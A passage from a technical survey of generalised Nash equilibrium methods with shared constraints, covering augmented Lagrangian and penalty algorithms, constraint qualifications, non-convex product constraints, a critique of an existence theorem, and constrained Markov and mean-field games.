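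(ρ/2) max(0, g(x) + u/ρ)²,

which already has slope u where the constraint holds with equality. The players solve the penalised game approximately, and the new estimate is the larger of 0 and u + ρg(x). For the machines with ρ = 9 and u = 0, the first overload is 0.05 and the new estimate is 0.45. The next two rounds give overloads of 0.005 and 0.0005 and estimates of 0.495 and 0.4995. A purely quadratic charge would need a weight of 999 to match the third round. The method increases ρ only if a combined measure of violation and complementarity fails to shrink fast enough. To find a variational equilibrium, all the players use the same ρ and u.

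Kanzow and Steck report that their method solved all but one of a standard set of test problems, typically to an accuracy of around 10⁻¹⁰. On another problem, tightening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ about tripled the number of iterations, which they attribute to a very narrow feasible set.

### When the output breaks the constraints

An iterative method can converge to a profile that violates the constraints. Suppose two players choose numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1, and both minimise (x_1 − x_2)². Player 2 alone must satisfy 1/2 − x_1 ≤ 0. Every profile (a, a) with a of at least 1/2 is an equilibrium, and (3/4, 3/4) satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1/4. But if the augmented Lagrangian method starts at (0, 0), it may stay there. The penalty is added only to player 2's objective but depends only on x_1, which player 1 controls, so increasing ρ does not change either player's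 choice.

Kanzow and Steck describe the general behaviour using a second game, the feasibility game, in which each player ignores costs and only tries to minimise the violation of their own penalised constraints. Under a mild condition on the constraints that are not penalised, every limit point of the method (a profile that its output approaches again and again) satisfies the first-order conditions of the feasibility game. In the example, the profile (0, 0) satisfies these conditions because player 2 has no influence on the violation.

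An extended version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification rules out such outcomes. It requires that, at the profile x in question, each player i have a direction d_i in their own variables with

∇_i g_j(x)·d_i < 0 for every constraint j of player i with g_j(x) ≥ 0.

This condition means that each player can reduce all their violated or active constraints at once by changing only their own action. The ordinary version applies only to feasible profiles, while the extended version also covers infeasible ones. To see why the extended version makes limit points feasible, suppose that a limit point violates some of player i's constraints and that the method penalises all of that player's constraints. By the first-order condition, the gradients of the violated constraints, each multiplied by the size of its violation, sum to zero. But the inner product of this sum with d_i is negative,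 which is a contradiction. The argument still holds if some constraints are left out of the penalty, because their multipliers are non-negative and d_i also reduces the active ones among them.

If the constraints are convex in the player's own action, a strictly feasible reply supplies the direction. Suppose that, with the others' actions fixed at x_-i, player i has a reply y_i with margin s, so that g_j(y_i, x_-i) ≤ −s for every j. A convex function never dips below its tangents, so

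g_j(x) + ∇_i g_j(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≤ g_j(y_i, x_-i) ≤ −s.

For any constraint with g_j(x) ≥ 0, the direction d_i = y_i − x_i therefore satisfies

∇_i g_j(x)·d_i ≤ −s − g_j(x) < 0.

Moving towards y_i reduces every constraint violation at once, each at an initial rate of at least the margin plus its current violation. In this sense, Slater's condition guarantees that an algorithm's output is feasible.

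The guarantee depends on stating the condition player by player. A joint Slater point gives a direction in which all players can move together to reduce the violations, but the feasibility game allows only individual moves. In the matching example, (3/4, 3/4) is a joint Slater point, but player 2 has no strictly feasible reply when player 1 chooses 0. Checking the condition only at feasible profiles is not enough either, because it has to rule out infeasible limit points, whose locations are not known in advance. Requiring it for every combination of the other players' local actions would be enough, but would exclude the example of 100 agents with a capacity of 120.

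Those agents do not need it, because Kanzow and Steck prove that, for convex shared constraints, limit points are feasible whenever X is non-empty, provided that any constraints outside the penalty are well behaved. All the players then try to reduce the same violation, so their separate first-order conditions combine into those of a single convex minimisation problem. Every local minimum of such a problem is global, and the minimum value is zero because a feasible profile exists. If the players in the matching example share the constraint, the penalty also applies to player 1, who raises x_1 to at least 1/2, and player 2 follows.

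A joint Slater point is still useful for shared constraints, but for a different reason, which is that it ensures the limit points of the version with common multipliers are equilibria as well as feasible. Kanzow and Steck prove this under constant positive linear dependence, a condition that is weaker than Slater's and that linear constraints always satisfy.

### A method without multipliers

In November 2026, Tatarenko and colleagues proposed a method that uses no prices. It replaces the shared constraints with a smooth penalty whose minimisers over the local sets are exactly the profiles in X. Finding the variational equilibrium then becomes a two-level problem. At the lower level, the players minimise the penalty, and at the upper level, they look among the minimisers for a profile that solves the variational inequality for their costs.

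Let P(x) be the gradient of the penalty. At time t, the players replace x by

x − γP(x) − ηε_tF(x)

and move each action to the nearest point of its local set. The step sizes γ and η are fixed, while the weight ε_t shrinks towards zero. Early on, the costs have a strong influence, and later the penalty dominates. This amounts to a quadratic penalty method whose weight grows over time, with a single step taken at each weight.

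The speed of convergence depends on how ε_t shrinks. Each value of ε_t has a balance point, where the pull of the costs and the push of the penalty cancel out. This point stays far from the equilibrium if ε_t shrinks slowly, but if ε_t shrinks fast, the players' steps become too weak to keep up with it. Under a local error bound, setting ε_t proportional to 1/t^(2/3) makes these two errors shrink at the same rate, and the squared distance to the equilibrium is O(1/t^(2/3)). A global error bound allows ε_t proportional to 1/t and a squared distance of O(1/t). Reducing the guaranteed distance to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many steps in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

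Slater's condition is used only as one way to get the error bound. If the local sets are bounded, a Slater point is enough for the faster rate. Linear constraints with polyhedral local sets also give that rate, even without a Slater point.

Suppose a single player has cost (x − 1)² and the constraint x ≤ 0. With a quadratic penalty and a weight of 0.001, the balance point is about 0.002. If the constraint is instead x² ≤ 0, which has no error bound, the penalty becomes x⁴/2 and the balance point is about 0.097. Both balance points converge to 0 as the weight shrinks, but the second converges much more slowly because its constraint lacks an error bound.

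In the distributed version, each agent keeps an estimate of everyone's actions and averages it with its neighbours' estimates before each step. If the local sets are bounded and the communication network is connected, the squared distance is again O(1/t). The agents do not exchange prices, but unlike in Yi and Pavel's method, each must be able to evaluate the whole shared constraint. The choice of method may therefore depend on whether the agents are willing to reveal how they use the common resource.

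Tatarenko and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games with known equilibria, averaging over 20 games in each setting. The centralised test had 10 players with three variables each and 500 nonlinear shared constraints, three of which held with equality at the equilibrium. For the same computing time, the new method came closer to the equilibrium than two other methods. One of these used 530 variables because it needed a multiplier for every constraint, and the other solved an optimisation problem at every step to get back into X. The step size γ was at the upper limit of the range for which the paper proves convergence, and the proof excludes that limit.

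A second test ran the distributed method on games with 10 agents, one variable each, and 4, 8 or 12 nonlinear constraints, but did not compare it with another method. The third compared it with a distributed price method on games with 5 agents, 20 variables each, and 300 linear constraints. The agents formed a chain in which each could communicate only with its neighbours. The new method was faster than both the standard and the accelerated version of the price method. This setting is hard for a price method, since all the agents have to agree on 300 prices by passing messages along the chain. The price method also ran without its convergence guarantee, because its theoretical step size was so small that the researchers multiplied it by a million. The results are good evidence for the new method where constraints greatly outnumber actions, but they provide little evidence about games with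 one or two shared limits.

### Learning from observed costs

All these methods assume that players know the slopes of their cost functions, but a driver in traffic, for example, may know only how long today's journey took. In payoff-based learning, players estimate the slopes by varying their actions at random and observing the resulting costs.

Suppose player 1 is at 0.5, where the slope of the cost (x_1 − 1)² is −1. The player tosses a coin to decide whether to try 0.6 or 0.4, and observes a cost of 0.16 or 0.36. Dividing the observed cost by the change in the action, +0.1 or −0.1, gives 1.6 or −3.6. Neither is a good estimate, but their average equals the slope, −1. With a change of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimates are 24.01 and −26.01, which also average −1. For costs that are not quadratic, smaller changes make the average more accurate, but they always make individual estimates noisier.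 Comparing two observations would reduce the noise, but in a game the other players may have changed their actions between them.

The player-and-price methods also work in this setting. In *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, each player observes only the prices and the values of their own cost and the shared constraints. The convergence proof for coupled constraints assumes that the game has a strictly convex potential, a single function whose slopes match those of every player's cost. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour later proved a convergence rate for strongly monotone games with linear shared constraints. Both approaches search for a price, so like the other price methods, they need a constraint qualification. Tatarenko and colleagues leave for future work a payoff-based version of their method that does not use prices.

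Random trials can also break the shared limit. Two machines at (3/4, 1/4) use the full capacity, so a trial in which both draw slightly more overloads the line. Methods with a logarithmic barrier avoid this by keeping every trial strictly inside the limits, which requires a Slater point to start from.

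## Limits that are not jointly convex

Rosen's theorem and the methods for convex limits both need the joint feasible set X to be convex. A limit that multiplies the players' actions together usually makes X non-convex, even if the limit is convex in each player's own action when the others' actions are fixed. Such limits are common when players choose their actions at random.

### Products of actions

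Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give an example with two players who each choose between two actions, A and B. Player i chooses B with probability x_i, independently of the other. If both choose B they use one unit of a resource, and otherwise they use none. Expected use may be at most 1/2, so the shared constraint is

x_1x_2 − 1/2 ≤ 0.

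For a fixed x_2, the left-hand side is linear in x_1, and player 1's reply set is an interval that starts at 0. But X is not convex. The profiles (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) are feasible, but at their midpoint, (3/4, 3/4), expected use is 9/16, which exceeds the limit.

Some limits on expected use are jointly convex. If each player who chooses B uses half a unit regardless of what the other does, expected use is (x_1 + x_2)/2, which is linear in the profile. Convexity can fail only when the effect of one player's action on use depends on the other's action.

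A common random signal also avoids the problem. The players can then assign any probabilities to the four combinations of actions, provided that (B, B) has probability at most 1/2. Boufous and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with such signals exists if the permitted distributions form a compact convex set. Without a signal, the probability of each combination must be the product of the players' separate probabilities, and an average of two such distributions is usually not of this form. For example, independent players can both choose A for certain or both choose B for certain, but they cannot use a single coin toss to decide which of the two they both choose.

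A constraint is player-by-player convex if g_j is convex in each player's own action when the others' actions are fixed. Every reply set is then convex, as in the example.

### Finding a feasible profile

When the constraints are jointly convex, minimising the largest constraint value over the local sets shows whether a feasible profile exists. When a constraint contains a product of the players' variables, that search can stop at an infeasible profile even though a feasible one exists. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and must satisfy 1/2 − x_1x_2 ≤ 0. The profile (1, 1) is feasible, but at (0, 0) the violation is 1/2 and neither player can reduce it alone, because the product stays at 0 if only one of them changes their number.

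It is easy to see where to look in this example, but not in larger problems. Suppose each player chooses 30 numbers between 0 and 1, and the constraint function is a weighted sum of products of one player's numbers with the other's. With player 2's numbers fixed, the function is linear in player 1's, so it has a minimum at which player 1's numbers are all 0 or 1. The same holds for player 2. Once player 1's numbers are fixed, the minimising numbers for player 2 are easy to find, but player 1 alone has 2³⁰ combinations of zeros and ones, about a billion.

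A 1986 result by Hans Witsenhausen, cited by Jordan and Kamgarpour, implies that finding a feasible profile is NP-hard even with two players and constraints of this type. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time. An algorithm for these games therefore usually has to start from a known feasible profile.

### A reply set that jumps

Jordan and Kamgarpour use another product to show what can go wrong with existence proofs. Two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 subject to

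(x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2) ≥ 0,

or −(x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2) ≤ 0 in the standard form. Both numbers must lie on the same side of 1/2, so X consists of two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2). There are many Slater points, such as (1, 1), which has a margin of 1/4. Player 2's reply set is

- the interval from 0 to 1/2 if x_1 is below 1/2,
- the interval from 0 to 1 if x_1 equals 1/2,
- the interval from 1/2 to 1 if x_1 is above 1/2.

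If x_1 drops from 1/2 to 0.499, player 2 loses every action above 1/2, so the reply set is not lower semicontinuous. If player 2 wants to choose 1, they have to switch to 1/2. The joint Slater points do not prevent this, because at x_1 = 1/2 player 2's own constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, which has no Slater point.

The usual proof fails because of the jump, but this game still has an equilibrium whenever the costs are continuous and convex in each player's own action. If the players are restricted to the upper square, the standard existence theorem gives an equilibrium. Suppose it is not an equilibrium of the original game, so that some player gains by crossing to a number below 1/2. Crossing is possible only if the other player is at 1/2. The crossing player must be at 1/2 too, since otherwise, by convexity, a small step down within the upper square would also have lowered that player's cost.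 The equilibrium is therefore (1/2, 1/2). By the same argument, if the lower square's equilibrium also fails in the original game, it is (1/2, 1/2) as well. Then 1/2 is each player's best choice both among the numbers above it and among the numbers below it, so (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium of the original game.

With three players, an equilibrium can fail to exist. Let each choose a number between 0 and 1, subject to the shared constraints

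x_1x_2x_3 ≤ 0 and (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2)(1 − x_3) ≤ 0.

Suppose three players each choose a number in [0, 1], and at least one must choose 0 and at least one must choose 1. The feasible profiles then form a closed loop of six edges of a cube. The players' costs are x_1(x_2 − x_3), x_2(x_3 − x_1) and x_3(x_1 − x_2). At (1, 0, 0), player 2 gains by moving to 1. Player 1 then gains by moving to 0, player 3 by moving to 1, player 2 by returning to 0, player 1 by returning to 1 and player 3 by returning to 0, which brings the profile back to (1, 0, 0). Partway along any edge, the one player who can move gains by continuing in the same direction, so the game has no equilibrium. All the costs and constraints are linear in each player's own action, so player-by-player convexity does not guarantee existence, even when every constraint is shared.

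### Jordan and Kamgarpour's existence theorem

Jordan and Kamgarpour add a condition on the edge of X. At every feasible profile, each player must have a direction in their own variables that relaxes all the active constraints at once. This condition resembles the extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition for Kanzow and Steck's method, but applies only at feasible profiles. The touching squares violate it because both slopes are zero at (1/2, 1/2). Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists if the condition holds, X is non-empty, and the costs and constraints are player-by-player convex.

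The proof uses one connected component of X, a piece whose points are all joined to one another within X. The first step is to argue that this component is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving it. Every convex set is contractible, but a ring, for example, is not. With two players, the idea is to flatten the component by sliding player 2's action to the centre of their reply set, and then to slide what remains to one point.

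Next, the players reply one after another, each choosing their best action within the component. They cannot reply simultaneously, because their separate replies may together lead out of X. A small penalty on large actions makes each best reply unique, and if the reply sets vary continuously, so does the outcome of the whole round. Eilenberg, Montgomery and Begle proved in the 1940s and 1950s that a continuous map from a compact contractible set to itself has a fixed point. At that point a full round of replies changes nothing, so every player is already playing a best reply within the component. Reply sets are convex, so any permitted move by one player stays in the same component, and no one can gain by moving to another. Letting the penalty shrink to zero gives an equilibrium of the original game.

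This argument has a gap, and the theorem is false as stated, because the condition allows directions that lead out of a player's local set. Suppose each of the three players on the cube also chooses a second number, s_i, between 0 and 1. Add s_1 + s_2 + s_3 to the left-hand side of both constraints and leave the costs unchanged. Feasibility forces every s_i to be 0, so the game is the same as before and still has no equilibrium. Yet the condition now holds everywhere, because lowering s_i would relax both constraints, even though no player can lower it below 0.

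Requiring the direction to stay inside the local set repairs the theorem but leaves little in it that is new. Each player then has a strictly feasible reply at every feasible profile. That reply remains permitted when the others' actions change slightly, so the set of x_-i that leave player i a permitted reply is open. This set is also closed, and the others' local sets are connected, so player i has a permitted reply to every x_-i. All the conditions of Debreu's theorem then hold, and that theorem already gives an equilibrium.

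The proof's method can still work where neither theorem applies. In the paper's example with two separate pieces, where (x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2) lies between 1/111 and 1/11, player 2 has no feasible reply to x_1 = 1/2. The repaired condition fails at about (0.518, 1), where player 2 could relax the active constraint only by going above 1. But within each piece the reply sets vary continuously, and each piece is contractible, so by the same argument each contains an equilibrium. The theorem also does not include Rosen's as a special case. The disc x_1² + x_2² ≤ 1 is convex, but at (0, 1) the constraint has zero slope in x_1, so player 1 has no direction that relaxes it to first order.

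### Staying strictly inside the limits

Jordan and Kamgarpour also propose an algorithm for potential games, whose potential Φ changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost whenever only that player moves. Each player adds the same logarithmic barrier to their cost and minimises

J_i(x) − η(log(−g_1(x)) + … + log(−g_m(x))),

where η is a small positive number. The barrier grows without limit as any constraint runs out of slack. In each round, all the players take a step down the slope of this expression and move the result back into their local sets.

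The barrier acts like a multiplier equal to η divided by the remaining slack. For the two machines with η = 0.01, the method converges with about 0.019 units of capacity unused, which gives a multiplier of about 0.519. As η shrinks, the slack goes to zero and the multiplier approaches 1/2, the value common to both machines at the variational equilibrium.

Since the barrier is the same for everyone, adding it to Φ gives a potential for the modified game, and the players' separate steps together make one descent step on this potential. The step size shrinks as the current margin shrinks, so every profile between the old one and the new one keeps at least half of each constraint's slack, and the players never break a limit while learning. Each player must observe the slope of their own cost, the values of the shared constraints, and the slopes of those constraints in their own variables, but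 the players need not communicate.

The method needs a strictly feasible start. The convergence proof also assumes that, near the edge of X, the players can always move jointly within their local sets in a direction that relaxes the nearly active constraints at some minimum rate. Under these and some smoothness assumptions, one of the first O(ε⁻³) profiles is an ε-approximate equilibrium, at which no player can gain more than ε by a permitted move. Making ε ten times smaller may therefore take 1,000 times as many rounds. The corresponding result for potential games without shared limits needs only O(ε⁻²) rounds.

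Because the path never leaves the strictly feasible region, the starting point determines which piece the players end up in. In the game on the touching squares, suppose both players want to choose 1, with costs (x_i − 1)², and start at (1/4, 1/4). The barrier keeps them in the lower square, and they approach (1/2, 1/2) as η shrinks. At (0.499, 0.499), neither can gain more than about 0.001. But (1/2, 1/2) is not an equilibrium, because either player could move to 1 and reduce their cost by 1/4. The assumption about directions near the edge rules out this case.

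Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the method on two games. In the first, two players share the benefit of a joint effort subject to x_1x_2 ≤ 0.15, which makes X non-convex. The path stayed feasible and ended at an approximate equilibrium close to the limit. In the second, five players each send between 0 and 10 units of flow along their own route through a network. Each earns 42 per unit and bears the congestion costs of the links on their route. Two links have capacities of 2.7 and 7. The players started from half a unit each. The largest gain available to any player fell towards zero, and neither link was ever overloaded. The capacity limits are linear, so X is convex in the routing game, and only the two-variable game tests the method on non-convex limits.

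### Limits on long-run cost

In a Markov game the players act repeatedly, and their actions affect a state that carries over from one period to the next. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) gives an example in which several factories each choose clean or dirty production. The state is polluted if at least one factory chose dirty production in the previous period, and pollution-free otherwise. Player i's stationary policy π_i assigns a probability to each action in each state. A constrained Markov game also limits some long-run cost, such as the expected total over an episode, a discounted sum or the average per period.

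These limits are usually not jointly convex, because the probability of each combination of actions is the product of the players' separate probabilities. They need not even be convex in one player's own policy, since that policy also affects which states occur. But when the others' policies are fixed, a player can describe their own policy by how often it leads to each pair of state and action. Long-run costs are linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set, so each player can find a best reply by solving a linear program.

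Write C_i(π_i, π_-i) for player i's long-run constrained cost and α_i for its limit. The uniform Slater condition requires a single margin ζ > 0 such that, for every player i and all policies π_-i of the others, player i has a policy π_i with

C_i(π_i, π_-i) ≤ α_i − ζ.

In the example with actions A and B, either player can bring expected use to zero by choosing A, so the condition holds with ζ = 1/2. The condition fails if some of the players can use up a budget by themselves.

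Altman and Shwartz showed in 2000 that, under conditions of this type, constrained Markov games with finitely many states and actions have equilibria in stationary policies, for both discounted and average costs. The usual fixed-point argument works with the frequencies, and strict feasibility again rules out jumps in the reply sets. Altman and Shwartz also describe the stationary equilibria as fixed points of a system of linked linear programs.

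Stationary policies are not always enough in larger classes of games, because equilibrium strategies in stochastic games may have to depend on the whole history of play (Altman and colleagues, 2008). *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* considers two players whose actions contribute separately to the rewards and to the movement of the state. It proves that there is a pair of stationary policies from which neither player can gain by switching, even to a policy that uses the whole history.

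### When a price cannot replace the limit

For a single decision-maker with long-run limits, strong duality holds, so some price on the constrained cost makes the minimum total bill equal to the lowest permitted cost, as in the example with the limit x ≤ 1/2. Alatur and colleagues show that strong duality can fail with several players.

Their example is the game with actions A and B. The players share one cost, which is 1 if both choose A, 0 if both choose B and 2 if they choose differently. (The paper uses rewards, here subtracted from 4.) The expected cost is

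1 + x_1 + x_2 − 3x_1x_2.

Its minimum subject to x_1x_2 ≤ 1/2 is about 0.91, reached when both players choose B with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71).

If we replace the limit with a price λ per unit of expected use and refund λ/2, the total bill is lowest either when both players choose A, where it is 1 − λ/2, or when both choose B, where it is λ/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, reached at λ = 1. So we cannot use any price to prove that the cost must be at least 0.91. At λ = 1, both choosing B for certain is one of the options with the lowest bill, but it uses twice the permitted amount.

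This failure occurs even though the uniform Slater condition holds and shadow prices exist. At the best permitted profile, each player's own conditions hold with the multiplier 3 − √2, or about 1.59. If the players have to pay that price, each is indifferent between A and B, and the profile is an equilibrium of the priced game. But the profiles in which both choose A or both choose B are also equilibria, and after a small disturbance either player would do better to move towards one of these, so the price does not steer the players to the best permitted profile.

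Alatur and colleagues trace the failure to the requirement that the players' policies be independent. A central controller with a coin could have both players choose A on heads and B on tails. Expected use would be exactly 1/2, and expected cost would be 1/2, the value predicted from the price. The players lose the difference, about 0.41, because they have no common signal.

*The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* instead solves a sequence of games with prices, updating the prices after each one, and shows that the sequence of solutions forms a Nash solution whose policies change over time. In the example, a price that keeps moving above and below 1 could make the players alternate between A and B. Alternating would replace the coin toss and give an average use of 1/2, but the players would exceed the limit in every other round. That may be acceptable for a monthly energy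 budget but not for a limit on collisions.

### Learning in constrained Markov games

Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm for Markov potential games in which the players take turns changing their policies instead of paying a price. It starts from a feasible joint policy. Each player solves their own constrained problem with the others' policies fixed, and the player who would improve the most switches to their new policy. Each switch improves the potential by more than ε/2, and the potential is bounded, so the process ends at an ε-approximate equilibrium. With two players, six periods and costs between 0 and 1 per period, reaching a 0.1-approximate equilibrium takes at most 240 switches. Every intermediate joint policy has to be feasible, because otherwise the process can get stuck at one that breaks the limit.

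If there is only one constraint, there is a simple way to find a feasible start. A planner ignores the players' own costs and minimises the constrained cost over all joint policies. At least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, so the planner can split it into separate instructions for each player. But the planner has to consider every combination of the players' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

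When the players must learn how the state changes, the number of observations they need depends on the uniform Slater margin ζ. If they can sample from any state, the bound on this number is proportional to 1/(ε³ζ²), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. In an experiment, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid under a limit of 0.1 expected collisions. The algorithm found an equilibrium in which they collided with probability 0.1, whereas one solution of the problem with a penalty in place of the limit made them collide every time.

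Taking turns requires coordination, which competing firms may refuse. Jordan and colleagues' method has all players update at once, each observing only the state and their own actions and costs. The method penalises moving far from the current joint policy, adding the penalty to both the potential and the constraint. A strong enough penalty makes each update a convex problem. The players solve it approximately, taking gradient steps that lower their own cost while the constraint has slack and steps that lower the constraint's value otherwise.

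This method also needs a strictly feasible start and an assumption that the paper calls a uniform Slater condition. The assumption requires all the convex subproblems, wherever they are centred, to have Slater points with a common margin. Despite the shared name, this condition does not concern whether one player can meet the limit whatever the others do.

With exact slopes, the method reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium in O(ε⁻⁴) steps. If the players have to estimate slopes from play, the bound rises to about ε⁻⁷ samples, compared with ε⁻⁵ for the best comparable method without constraints. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that the method, unlike their barrier method, may break the limit while it runs. The analysis also assumes that the players all make the same random choice of which intermediate policy to keep, so they are not fully independent.

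Jordan and colleagues tested it with two, four and eight factories. Clean production earned 2 and dirty production earned 4, with a tax of 4 per period in the polluted state. To guarantee enough output, the constraint capped the expected number of clean choices at 12 per episode. The policies converged to an equilibrium that approximately met this limit. In a second test, small electricity producers kept their expected total supply within 16 units.

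When a limit applies only to an expected total, some episodes can exceed it. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (2025) studies budgets that players may never exceed. It turns such a budget into a restriction on the actions available at each point. Truncating and rounding the costs keeps the number of cases manageable, and the resulting algorithm finds approximately feasible equilibria in polynomial time.

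Uniform strict feasibility also appears in games whose actions are functions. *State constrained convex Nash equilibrium problems coupled with linear hyperbolic PDEs* (2026) studies players whose choices jointly drive a physical system, such as one that carries waves. It discusses a condition from earlier work, "strict uniformity of feasible responses", under which a generalised Nash equilibrium is the limit of ordinary Nash equilibria.

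### Very large populations

A mean-field game replaces a large population with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the average. Shared limits then cause a problem unrelated to convexity. Suppose average use may not exceed c. At a feasible profile, no player's deviation can break this limit, so it rules out none of their replies. Under the usual definition, a feasible profile is therefore an equilibrium only if it would also be one without the limit.

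A price restores the limit's effect because each player pays it, however small they are. *A variational mean field game of controls with free final time* (2026) cites a paper on crowds with a maximum density whose title sums up this idea as "pressure equals price". In these models, players face an extra cost for passing through a full area, but none where there is room. Much of the recent work on constraints in mean-field games concerns a different kind of limit. In *Ergodic Mean Field Games of Controls with State Constraints* (2026), for example, each player must keep their own state within a given region, whatever the rest of the population does.
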